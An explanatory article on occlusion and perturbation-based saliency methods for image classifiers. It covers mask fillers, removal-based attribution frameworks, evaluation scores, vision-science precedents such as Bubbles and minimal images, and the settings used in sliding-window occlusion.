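# Occlusion and perturbation-based attribution for neural networks

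## How hiding part of an input measures its importance

Occlusion and perturbation-based attribution methods find which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. These methods hide or alter part of the input, run the network again, and treat the change in the output as a measure of how much that part mattered. Researchers developed many of them for image classifiers, which take a grid of pixel values and return a probability for each category on a fixed list ("sheep", "cow", "goldfish"). The same procedure works for the columns of a table or the words of a sentence.

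In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran ResNet50, a standard classifier of the time, on a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. Its predictions included "cow". By masking the photograph in many different ways, they traced the cow score to the black sheep. They suggested that the training data might have contained few black sheep. That explanation is a guess, but anyone who can run the network can check whether the black sheep raised the cow score by covering it and seeing whether the score goes down.

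The *score* is the number being explained, here the probability of "cow". Some researchers prefer to use the logit, the network's raw value for a category before the final step, softmax, converts these values into probabilities that add up to 1. A *saliency map* is an array that gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the score, usually shown as a heat map over the picture. Each map belongs to one input and one score. For a photograph of two birds, the classifier in the same paper gave 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", and the evidence for "person" lay mostly in the left-hand bird. A map for "bird" would instead show how important each part of the photograph was to the "bird" score. A *model call* is one run of the network on one input. Each masked picture requires its own model call, so the number of calls is a natural measure of how much computation a method needs.

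### Masks and fillers

A classifier expects a value at every pixel, so nobody can simply leave a region out. Something has to go in its place, and that something is the *filler*: a constant colour, noise, a blurred copy of the picture, or content from a generative model. A *mask* m is an array of values from 0 to 1 laid over the input x, where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. The picture that goes into the network is then

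masked input = x·m + filler·(1 − m)

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, the filler has 120 and the mask has 0.25 at that point, the network receives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses this formula for two fillers, an average colour and random noise. In its third option, blur, the mask sets the width of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing the picture with one blurred copy.

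Blur also shows that "hiding" is hard to define. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes a strict test, under which a method removes values only if changing them, while keeping the visible ones fixed, leaves the result the same. Filling the region with a constant colour passes this test, but blurring fails because the blurred region still depends on the original values. A large smooth object such as a mountain, for example, remains fairly visible after blurring.

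Passing the test does not make a filler neutral, though. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two inputs, applied to the point (1, 1), where its output is 1. If the filler is 0 for both inputs, hiding either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so the two look equally important. If the filler is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, hiding the first replaces a 1 with a 1 and changes nothing, so all the importance moves to the second. Both calculations are correct, and the model and prediction are the same in each. Because the importance scores depend on the filler, a saliency map is incomplete unless it states which filler was used.

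### Three choices behind every method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee found 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, and argued that three choices are enough to specify any of them. The first is how to remove a feature, which for images mostly means choosing what to fill the hidden area with. The second is which behaviour of the model to measure. Most image methods measure the probability of a category. If a method measures the model's error on a labelled example instead, the map shows which parts made the prediction more correct, rather than higher. The third is how to summarise the results, either as a number for each part or as a selected set of important parts.

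In Covert and colleagues' framework, which parts to hide follows from the summary rather than being a separate choice. Defining a region's importance as the fall in score when that region alone disappears requires hiding regions one at a time. Averaging over many combinations requires hiding many combinations, and searching for the smallest decisive region requires whichever masks the search leads to. Under this framework, sliding-window occlusion and RISE, a random-mask method, differ only in the summary, since both use a constant filler and measure the model's prediction.

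The summary matters so much because the complete record, which covers every combination of visible and hidden regions, is too large to collect. Four regions have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but a 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹, about 563 trillion, and each requires a model call. Hiding the 49 squares one at a time takes 49 calls, plus one for the intact picture. Every practical method uses a tiny part of the record and relies on that part being representative, or at least useful.

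Explanations of the same model can differ depending on how features are removed and how the effects are summarised. Covert and colleagues combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarising, and applied all thirty methods to one model that predicts from 12 personal details whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. They compared the results for 256 people. Averaging the score over all sets of features that include a given feature produced values far from those of the other four summaries. Among the removal strategies, fixed default values and values drawn uniformly at random gave noticeably different results from strategies that took some account of the data. The model was tree-based and used tabular data, so these results are weak evidence of how much explanations would differ for photographs.

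### Intervening on the input and taking a gradient

There is a much cheaper way to get a map. The gradient of the score gives, for every pixel at once, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Fong and Vedaldi describe gradient maps as a straight-line approximation to the network f around the original picture x₀:

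f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

This approximation is exact for infinitesimal changes, but covering a sheep is a much larger change, for which it can be badly wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature can substantially change the prediction and still have a gradient near zero if the score is flat around the input.

Suppose a classifier gives an image a logit of 10, which the logistic function (the two-category version of softmax) converts to a probability of 0.99995. Hiding the animal's head lowers the logit by 12, to −2, and the probability falls to about 0.12. The straight-line approximation predicts a fall of only about 0.0005, because the logistic curve is almost flat at the starting point. Using the logit as the score would fix the problem in this example, which is one reason to state the choice of score when reporting results.

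Fong and Vedaldi raise a different objection. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so its gradient is just the list of weights. That list is the same for every picture, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. They expect the problem to be smaller but still present in neural networks, and they offer it as an explanation of why gradient maps tend to be diffuse, with strong values where the picture contains nothing obviously relevant.

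Hiding a region is an intervention, in which someone changes the input and observes how the network responds. Covert and colleagues connect it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for one circumstance. If covering the grass in a picture lowers the score for "cow", then the classifier's output for that picture depends on the grass. We can draw this conclusion only about the network, not about cows in general. The two pictures also differ in more than the missing grass, because filler has replaced it.

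The two families overlap more in their algorithms than in their definitions. Methods that optimise a mask often use gradients to adjust it, but they still judge importance by the network's score on the masked picture. A *black-box method* uses no gradients and needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a network whose internals are inaccessible.

### Deletion, preservation and the four-cell example

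Fong and Vedaldi describe a "deletion game" and a "preservation game". In the first, the goal is to find a *deletion mask*, which hides as little of the input as possible while making the score collapse. In the second, the goal is to find a *preservation mask*, which shows as little as possible while keeping the score high. The two masks are not always negatives of each other, as a very small example can show.

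Suppose a picture consists of four cells in a row, A, B, C and D. The score is 0.9 if at least one of A and B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. For example, A and B might each contain a sheep, and the classifier might need to see only one to report "sheep". Assume the filler is neutral, so that the score depends only on which cells are visible. What values should A and B have in a good saliency map?

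Hiding one cell at a time gives all four cells a score of zero. Without A the network's score is still 0.9, because B remains, and the same is true of A when B is hidden. Starting from a fully hidden picture and showing one cell at a time gives 0.8 to A and to B, and zero to C and D. For the same network and picture, the smallest deletion mask hides both A and B, while the smallest preservation mask shows only one of them, which can be either.

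A compromise comes from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of a cell is the rise in score when the cell appears, averaged over every order in which one could reveal the cells. A raises the score by 0.8 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and by nothing in the other half, so its value is 0.4. B also gets 0.4, and the two add up to the whole difference between 0.9 and 0.1. That looks like a good map, and it is certainly better than four zeros. It still loses something, which becomes visible next to two other imaginary classifiers that also score 0.9 on the full picture and 0.1 on an empty one:

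| Value for A (B gets the same) | A or B is enough | A and B each add 0.4 | Both A and B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on hiding A alone | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rise on showing A alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are identical in three situations that anyone debugging the classifier would want to tell apart. Each of the simpler measurements distinguishes them, but hiding one cell at a time gives A and B values of zero when either cell is enough on its own. A map of the four-cell example should probably at least give A and B equal values, higher than those of C and D. Such a map still can't show that either A or B is enough, because it has only one number per cell.

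This kind of redundancy is common in real pictures, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Covert and colleagues encountered it when they explained how a network classified a handwritten 4. They used a second network, trained to match the first one's output when parts of the input were missing, instead of a crude filler. This imitated missing pixels better but made removing them one at a time less informative. Each removal had a negligible effect and the resulting map was full of noise, which they attributed to strong correlations between the pixels.

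### Three ways of scoring a map

Different methods can produce different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to compare them. Three measures are common in the literature on images. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the first two and reported results on all three.

The *deletion score* measures how early the network's score falls as pixels are removed from the intact picture. Pixels are set to a constant value in batches, starting with those the map ranks highest, and the network is run after each batch until none remain. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's score against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the network's score collapsed early. In the four-cell example, removing the cells in the order A, B, C, D gives scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and an area of 0.4 if the points are joined with straight lines.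 Removing C and D first gives an area of 0.8.

The *insertion score* runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture, restores the original pixels from the highest-ranked down, and again takes the area under the curve. This time a high area is good. With a neutral filler in place of blur, the order A, B, C, D gives 0.8 in the four-cell example and the order C, D, A, B gives 0.4. A map that puts A first and B last gets 0.8 on both measures, the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. (Covert and colleagues plot the network's error instead of its probability, so in their tables low insertion and high deletion scores are the good ones.)

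The *pointing game* compares a map with a box that a person has drawn around the object in each picture. The map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box. The result is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the object categories. Only the peak counts, so in a four-cell picture with a box around A and B, a map with its peak at A scores a hit whatever its value at B.

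## Earlier uses in vision science: noise, bubbles and minimal images

Vision scientists were altering pictures to find out which parts mattered well before anyone did so with neural networks. A human observer is a black box in much the same sense as a network whose internals are inaccessible, because an experimenter can change the picture and record the answer but cannot compute a gradient. The experiments on people also ran into two difficulties that arise with networks. Several parts of a picture may each be enough for the right answer, and an observer who sees only fragments may rely on different evidence from one who sees the whole picture.

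### Reverse correlation

In a reverse correlation experiment, the observer sees one of two known pictures, X or Y, covered in random noise, and reports which one it was. After many trials, the experimenter averages the noise patterns separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. If bright noise at a pixel made the answer "X" more likely, that pixel is brighter in the "X" average. Albert Ahumada and J. Lovell used the method in hearing research in 1971, and in 1996 Ahumada applied it to a visual task, judging whether two lines are aligned.

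The array that results is a *classification image*. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, define it as

C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

where N_XY, for example, is the average noise pattern over the trials in which the picture was X and the observer answered "Y". The first bracket collects the noise that came with the answer "X", and the second collects the noise that came with "Y".

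What C means depends on a model of the observer. In the usual one, the linear amplifier model, the observer multiplies every pixel of the noisy picture by a fixed weight, adds up the products, adds some random internal noise Z, and answers "X" if the total reaches a criterion a:

s = (noisy picture)·T + Z, and the answer is "X" if s ≥ a

The array of weights T is the observer's *template*. If the noise at each pixel is independent and Gaussian with variance σ², the covariance between the noise at pixel i and the total s is σ²T_i. When s is high, the expected noise at pixel i is therefore higher by an amount proportional to T_i, with the same constant for every pixel. Averaged over many trials, C equals kT for some constant k. The template and the strength of the internal noise completely describe a linear observer.

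The template is the same kind of object as the gradient of a linear classifier. Reverse correlation with weak noise in effect estimates a gradient from answers alone.

The linear model describes human observers only roughly. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) says it explains a remarkable amount for such a simple model, but its fixed template leaves out nonlinear characteristics of biological vision.

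### Bubbles

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) hid parts of the image instead of adding noise. People can sort the same face by identity, gender or expression, and probably need different visual information for each. Gosselin and Schyns wanted a general method for finding this information from people's performance.

On each trial, the observer sees the picture through a few randomly placed Gaussian windows, each fully transparent at the centre and gradually becoming opaque away from it. If W is the pattern of windows, the observer sees the picture multiplied by W, pixel by pixel, on a plain background. W is a mask in the sense of the previous section, and the background is the filler. A more elaborate version first splits the picture into bands, from coarse outlines to fine detail, and gives each band its own windows, so the result can also show which level of detail helped.

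If there are too many windows, the observer is always right and the windows' positions carry no information, while too few make every answer a guess. The experimenter therefore adjusts the number during the session to hold accuracy steady. In their own version, Murray and Gold removed windows after two correct answers in a row and added some after a mistake. This procedure settles where the probability of two correct answers in a row is one half, so accuracy is √0.5, or about 71%. Their observers needed 30 windows on average.

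The map comes from dividing two sums, again pixel by pixel:

B = (sum of W over trials with a correct answer) / (sum of W over all trials)

If the windows had hard edges, the value at a pixel would be the proportion of correct answers among the trials in which that pixel was visible. RISE, described in a later section, uses nearly the same arithmetic, with a neural network's score in place of correct answers.

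The four-cell picture illustrates such a map. We can treat the score as the chance of a correct answer, which is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, as if the observer were guessing among ten options. Each cell is shown with probability one half, independently of the others. Accuracy is 0.9 whenever A is visible, so A gets that value, as does B. When C is visible, at least one of A and B is also visible three quarters of the time, so C gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, as does D. Only the differences between cells are informative, because an irrelevant cell gets the overall accuracy rather than zero.

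Gosselin and Schyns demonstrated the method with faces, partly because people need no training to sort them. The tasks were to identify the person, to say whether the face was male or female, and to say whether it was expressive. *Show me the features!*, by Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin, used the same three tasks to examine how far recognition depended on separate components of the face and how far on the face as a whole. The method also works on animals, because it does not depend on language or instructions. Trained pigeons used different features to tell happy faces from neutral ones than to tell men from women, and in both tasks the features they used overlapped with those that Gosselin and Schyns had found in people.

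Unlike most saliency maps for networks, a bubbles map describes how an observer does a task over a whole set of pictures. Averaging over faces makes sense only if the eyes and mouths are in roughly the same places in each picture. The map also shows what helps the observer answer correctly. In the framework of Covert and colleagues, this is like explaining a model's error on labelled examples instead of its prediction.

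### The dispute over Bubbles

Murray and Gold made two complaints about the method, one mathematical and one practical. The mathematical one starts from the linear observer. If the observer has no bias towards either answer, and the total s varies equally for both pictures, the expected bubbles map is

E[B] = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ (T × (X − Y))

Here u and v are constants, b is the shape of one window, ∗ means blurring and × means multiplying pixel by pixel. The map therefore shows the template multiplied by the difference between the two pictures, blurred twice by the window.

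Suppose a picture has three pixels and X and Y differ only at the first two, so that X − Y is (1, 1, 0). An observer relies on the first pixel and, mistakenly, on the third, so T is (1, 0, 1). Reverse correlation recovers (1, 0, 1), up to scale. Ignoring the blur and the constant, Bubbles recovers (1, 0, 0). It misses the observer's reliance on the third pixel because that reliance makes no systematic difference to whether the answer is correct.

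The bubbles map can be calculated from the classification image with this formula, but not the other way round. Murray and Gold concluded that Bubbles is superfluous for a linear observer. They suggested that its reputation for needing fewer trials may come only from the double blur, since a coarse map takes less data to estimate.

Gosselin and Schyns had described the relation differently. They called the information that a classification image recovers "represented" and the information that the stimulus objectively provides "available". On their account, a bubbles map shows the overlap of the two, the "potent" information. The formula makes this precise for linear observers, but Murray and Gold pointed out that the account can fail for others. Suppose someone has to judge the position of a line relative to a second line that never moves. The fixed line alone doesn't indicate the right answer,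 so it provides no available information. Hiding it would still make the task harder, so it would show up as potent.

The practical complaint, that showing only fragments can change how the observer does the task, matters more for neural networks. Gosselin and Schyns had foreseen this and run a control experiment, in which people identified whole faces, faces reduced to the regions that Bubbles had marked as helpful, and faces reduced to the unhelpful regions. People were about as accurate with the helpful regions as with whole faces, and much less accurate with the unhelpful regions.

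Murray and Gold found this inconclusive. The experimenters had given all the pictures the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had higher contrast when shown alone than in a whole face. Equal accuracy would be weak evidence in any case. If a face has several redundant features and people normally use one of them, a person who sees fragments will use whichever feature is visible. The map then marks all these features, and a picture containing them all is as easy to recognise as the whole face.

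To show that this happens, they chose a task that Gold, Murray and two other researchers had already studied with reverse correlation. The stimulus is a Kanizsa square, made of four discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inwards, people see a square whose sides run through the empty space between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look "fat" or "thin", and the observer has to say which. In a "fragmented" version, all the wedges face the same way and no square appears.

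Three students did the task through bubbles, in two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials each. In the fragmented version, every student's map peaked at two or three discs. In the reverse correlation experiments, all three original observers and five more whom Murray tested later had used a single disc for the same task. With the illusory square, one of the students relied on a single disc, whereas every observer in the reverse correlation experiments had used one or two whole sides. The groups were small and consisted of different people, and the discs differed somewhat in size, colour and angle, but the results for the fragmented version did not overlap.

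The noise in reverse correlation might conceivably have been the disruptive element. Murray and Gold thought this unlikely, partly because the contrast energy people need for such tasks rises roughly linearly with the power of the noise, as expected if they use the same strategy at every noise level. Contrast energy is a quantity that grows with the square of the contrast.

Bubbles also cannot detect the use of blank regions, because a window over a blank region shows the same grey as the background around it. Reverse correlation had shown that observers of the illusory square used the blank regions between the discs, where the illusory sides run. Occlusion of a neural network's input has the same limitation. Covering a grey area with the same grey leaves the input unchanged, so the area gets zero importance whatever its role in the network's calculation.

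Gosselin and Schyns replied in "No troubles with bubbles". Murray and Gold (2004), who dispute this reply in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, say that Gosselin and Schyns accepted the proof but thought the linear model too limited to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. Murray and Gold countered that many nonlinear models are nearly linear over a narrow range of stimuli, and that nobody had offered any other rigorous analysis of the method.

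Gosselin and Schyns also argued that Bubbles can recover the template after all. If each window is a single pixel, the blur disappears, and dividing the map by X − Y leaves T. The division is impossible where the two pictures are identical, and Murray and Gold listed several experiments in which people rely on such places. It's also unreliable where the pictures are nearly identical, because dividing by a difference of 0.01 multiplies the statistical noise a hundredfold.

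Gosselin and Schyns reported new experiments with faces on whether Bubbles changes observers' strategies. One compared Bubbles with reverse correlation and found roughly similar strategies. Murray and Gold objected that Gosselin and Schyns had calculated the classification image wrongly, by treating a task with many different faces as if it had one template. Another experiment varied the number of windows, but it used 400 to 700 tiny ones, while the earlier studies had used about 25 larger ones. With hundreds of tiny windows, some part of every feature is nearly always visible, so the observer has little reason to switch strategies.

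Murray and Gold have the stronger logical argument, since a single task in which fragments change people's strategies refutes the general claim that they don't. How often this happens is a separate question, and the effect may be small for faces. Comparisons of people's abilities with whole faces and faces seen through windows have since suggested that hiding much of a face does little to change how people process it. The two sides were also close to agreeing on a remedy. Murray and Gold proposed multiplying every pixel by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so that the whole picture stays visible, and they thought that many tiny windows would work similarly.

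A trained classifier has fixed weights and can't switch strategy between trials, but its bubbles map is still ambiguous. The map of the four-cell picture gives A and B the same value. It would be the same for an observer who weighs both sheep equally and for one who looks at A and turns to B only when A is missing.

### Minimal images

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest image fragments that people can still recognise. They started with a picture of an object that at least half of the participants could name. They then made five slightly reduced versions, four smaller crops and one copy at lower resolution, and showed these to new participants. They repeated this process with any version that at least half of the new participants recognised. The search stopped at a fragment that met this threshold when none of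 its five reduced versions did. Such a fragment is a *minimal image*, and it can be as small as 10 × 10 pixels.

The design needs many participants, because anyone who has already seen the whole eagle will recognise a small piece of its wing. Ullman's teaching slides, *Minimal Images Class*, report over 15,000 participants in total and an average of 16.9 minimal images per object class. An object therefore has many different fragments that are each enough for recognition. Each minimal image is like one of the previous section's preservation masks that cannot shrink further. A later section describes extremal perturbation, which searches for small image regions that are sufficient for a neural network's prediction.

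The sudden failure of recognition attracted the most attention. In one of Ullman's examples, 93% of participants recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised a slightly reduced version. In others, the rate fell from 79% to zero and from 88% to 14%. Ullman and colleagues called this difference the *recognition gap*. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.24, for the computer vision models of the day tested on the same fragments. Even models trained on minimal images could not reliably recognise the objects in them. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

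The comparison was slightly unfair to the models. The search had picked each pair of fragments because the human recognition rate fell from above one half to below it, which guaranteed a gap for humans, though not its size. The models' thresholds could have been elsewhere.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of human participants. The network was BagNet-33, an image classifier that bases its decision on patches of 33 × 33 pixels. At each step the program cropped the picture or lowered its resolution, and kept the version to which the network gave the highest probability for the correct category. It stopped when every further reduction brought that probability below 0.5. The average gap was 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.01, on the pictures that Ullman and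 colleagues had used. It was also large on a sample from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

This removes the evidence that only people show sharp drops. Funke and colleagues even used a stricter definition, comparing each minimal image with the best of its reduced versions, whereas the human study used the worst. The sizes of the drops are harder to compare. The network's 0.99 is a difference in a single network's softmax probability, which is often close to 0 or 1, while the human 0.71 is a difference in the share of people who answered correctly. People and the network do differ in which fragments are minimal.

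*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* later applied the search to the Sketchy dataset, whose pictures contain little texture, to measure how large the decisive features are. The networks could combine small features into larger ones using the spatial relations between them. Even so, letting a network combine information over areas larger than 47 × 47 pixels, about 4% to 5% of the picture, improved its performance very little. Like BagNet-33, these were convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so the figures may not apply to current models of other designs.

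### Fragile crops in neural networks

A minimal image is a special case, because the search for one deliberately looks for the limit of recognition. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) measured how often a small change to the visible region affects recognition at ordinary places in ordinary photographs. They tested three ImageNet classifiers of the time, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, on every square crop of a given size in 500 photographs.

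The program resized each crop to the network's input size and recorded whether the correct category was among the network's top five. It then compared each crop with those produced by a *shift*, which moves the crop by one pixel, or a *shrink*, which makes its side two pixels shorter. A crop is a *fragile recognition image* if such a change turns a correct answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Under the "loose" definition, at least one of the possible shifts or shrinks has to change the result, and under the "strict" definition, all of them do. The strict version for shrinks is the closest equivalent of a human minimal image.

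Testing every crop is possible only with a machine. A 500 × 375 pixel photograph has about 425 × 300 = 127,500 positions for a square crop 75 pixels wide, and each position requires a model call. The search took about five minutes per photograph on eight graphics processors.

ResNet was the most fragile of the three. Under the loose definition for shrinks, almost one in 50 crops was fragile when the crop's side was 80% of the photograph's shorter side, and almost two in 25 were fragile at 20%. (The paper also calls this eight times as many, which does not fit its own fractions.) Under the strict definition, about one in 250 crops at the smaller size was fragile. Crops became fragile about equally often because an error appeared and because one disappeared.

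Some of these changes could be trivial, since a category that slips from fifth place to sixth counts as an error even if its probability barely drops. But Srivastava and colleagues also mapped the probability of the correct category and found frequent sharp drops between crops one or two pixels apart. Crops that already had the right size gave the same results, so resizing was not the cause.

They then tried to eliminate fragile crops by changing the training, using a smaller network and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. They tested data augmentation, which added crops to the training set, and regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. The regularisers included weight decay, random distortions of the pictures, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout was the most effective single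 regulariser. The largest overall improvement was for 12-pixel crops, where augmentation and regularisation each reduced fragile crops by more than 12%, but many remained.

Another possible explanation was that networks are sensitive to where an object lies in the frame. Pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response within an area, reduce that sensitivity. When Srivastava and colleagues moved a 12-pixel picture around on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed the network's answer 75% of the time with small pooling areas and 10% with large ones. For crops, enlarging the pooling areas reduced fragility by only about a tenth, and about 65% of the 12-pixel crops stayed fragile. Unlike moving a whole object, moving a crop also changes its content, because it removes a line of pixels on one side and adds another on the opposite side.

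People were much less sensitive to these changes. Srivastava and colleagues took 40 pairs of crops on which a network succeeded with one and failed with the other, and showed the two crops in each pair to separate groups of 20 people. Human success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56%. This comparison is biased in the opposite direction from the study by Ullman and colleagues, because the pairs were chosen for the network's failures.

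A smaller comparison searched for minimal images at matching sizes in six of the photographs from the human experiments. People had an average of 5.3 per photograph and the network had 13.4, with an overlap of less than 6% in every photograph. The human minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head and wing, while the network's contained mostly background.

Enlarging a crop to fill the whole input differs slightly from masking a picture, which leaves the visible part in place and surrounds it with filler. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with black around the crop instead of enlarging it, and reached the same conclusions. Moving the black mask by one pixel often changed the small network's answer, though one pixel is a much larger step in a picture 32 pixels wide than in a larger photograph.

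## Sliding-window occlusion

The crop experiments kept a small square of the picture and discarded the rest. Sliding-window occlusion does the opposite, hiding a small square and leaving everything else visible. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether a classifier identifies the object in a photograph or relies on the context around it. The algorithm is short:

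1. Run the network on the intact picture and record the score.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square, run the network again and record the new score.
3. Move the square to the right by a fixed number of pixels, the *stride*, and repeat. At the end of a row, move down by one stride and start again from the left.
4. Plot the drop in score for each position of the square.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself, so low values in their maps mark the important places. Most later work plots the drop in probability, so important places have high values.

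### The original experiments

Their network had eight layers and was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct category, the most probable category, and the total activity in one feature map of the fifth layer. A *feature map* is the grid of one learned filter's responses across the photograph. They chose the map that responded most strongly to the intact photograph.

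They showed the results for three test images. The first was a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". The answer stayed the same for most other positions of the square. The second image was a car. The strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct category depended most on the wheel. The third image contained several objects. Its strongest feature map responded to faces, while the score depended on the dog. A classifier combines many feature maps, so the most active one may have little influence on a particular category.

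Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was localising the objects. Three photographs can show that a network does this sometimes, but not how often. Other occlusion maps have been harder to interpret. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applied 50-pixel windows to a medical classifier, and the map gave considerable importance to the margins of the image. The paper calls this map uninformative, but the classifier may really have depended on the margins, in which case the map correctly revealed a flaw in the classifier.

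In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network responded similarly to the same part of different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the right eye in each, then the left eye, then the nose, and then random parts for comparison. For each photograph, they subtracted the network's internal values for the masked picture from those for the intact one and kept only the signs of the differences. They then measured how often the signs disagreed between photographs. Low disagreement means that hiding the part changed the internal values in similar directions for different dogs.

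| Hidden part | Disagreement, layer 5 | Disagreement, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, covering the eyes or nose changed the activations more consistently across pictures than covering random parts, which Zeiler and Fergus took as evidence that the network implicitly matches parts across pictures. At layer 7 the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers were distinguishing between breeds. The sample was only five faces, and position could explain some of the consistency. If the faces were framed alike, the left eye was in roughly the same place in every photograph, while the random patches were not.

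### Positions and overlaps

Suppose the picture is W pixels wide, the window k pixels wide and the stride s. The left edge of the window starts at 0 and can go no further than W − k, so there are (W − k)/s + 1 horizontal positions, with the division rounded down if it leaves a remainder. A square picture has the same number of vertical positions, which gives

number of positions = ((W − k)/s + 1)²

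Each position takes one model call. For an input 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the formula gives:

| Window k | Stride s | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 49 |
| 64 | 8 | 441 |
| 16 | 8 | 729 |
| 29 | 3 | 4,356 |
| 10 | 1 | 46,225 |

Researchers still use the method as a baseline, with very different settings. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of gigapixel images, sets both the window and the stride to one seventh of the image width, as in the first row. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a window of 16 and a stride of 8.

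If the stride is smaller than the window, the windows overlap and a pixel can have several drops, one for each window that covers it. With a window of 64 and a stride of 8, a pixel well away from the edges lies under 64 windows, while a corner pixel lies under only one. The medical study averaged the drops over all the windows that covered a pixel. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) adds the values up and rescales the whole map at the end. Adding up favours the pixels that the masks cover most often. Averaging avoids this, but it blurs the map over roughly the width of a window, so a smaller stride makes the map smoother without resolving much finer detail.

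A report of an occlusion map should therefore include these settings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends stating the number, size and stride of the masks when using RISE, and the same advice applies to sliding-window occlusion.

### Window size

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared windows 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog, for the category "tiger cat". They found that 35 pixels gave a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, chose 10 pixels for almost the same reason, but used a different filler. Both groups judged the maps by eye, so neither size is a safe default for another network.

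Window size affects which regions a map highlights as well as its resolution. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a picture with grey squares of different sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Because networks are nonlinear, the effect of hiding a large region is not the sum of the effects of hiding its pieces. A map made with large windows can therefore show dependence that no averaging of a small-window map would reveal.

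Occluding a small window can have little effect, partly because a good classifier can often compensate for a small gap, as Petsiuk and colleagues observed when they blurred small regions. However, Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, although at that size it was difficult to make sense of which pixels counted for the category and which against it.

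The same trade-off applies to signals that vary over time. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains classifiers that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain. It sets 50 consecutive values in one channel to zero, then moves the window by 25 values. Much larger windows could obscure local patterns, and much smaller ones might not disturb patterns that last longer.

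### Redundant evidence

In the four-cell example, where seeing either A or B is enough, a window one cell wide gives a drop of zero at every position. A window two cells wide gives a drop of 0.8 when it covers A and B, because it hides both sheep.

This is better, but the resulting map depends on where the windows fall. With a stride of one cell, a two-cell window covers AB, then BC, then CD, and the drops are 0.8, 0 and 0. If each cell gets the average over the windows that cover it, A gets 0.8 but B only 0.4, although the two cells have the same role. With a stride of two cells, both get 0.8. A three-cell window gives drops of 0.8 for ABC and 0 for BCD, so the irrelevant cell C gets 0.4, the same as B. If the sheep were in A and D instead, only a window as wide as the whole picture would hide both, so every smaller window would give a drop of zero.

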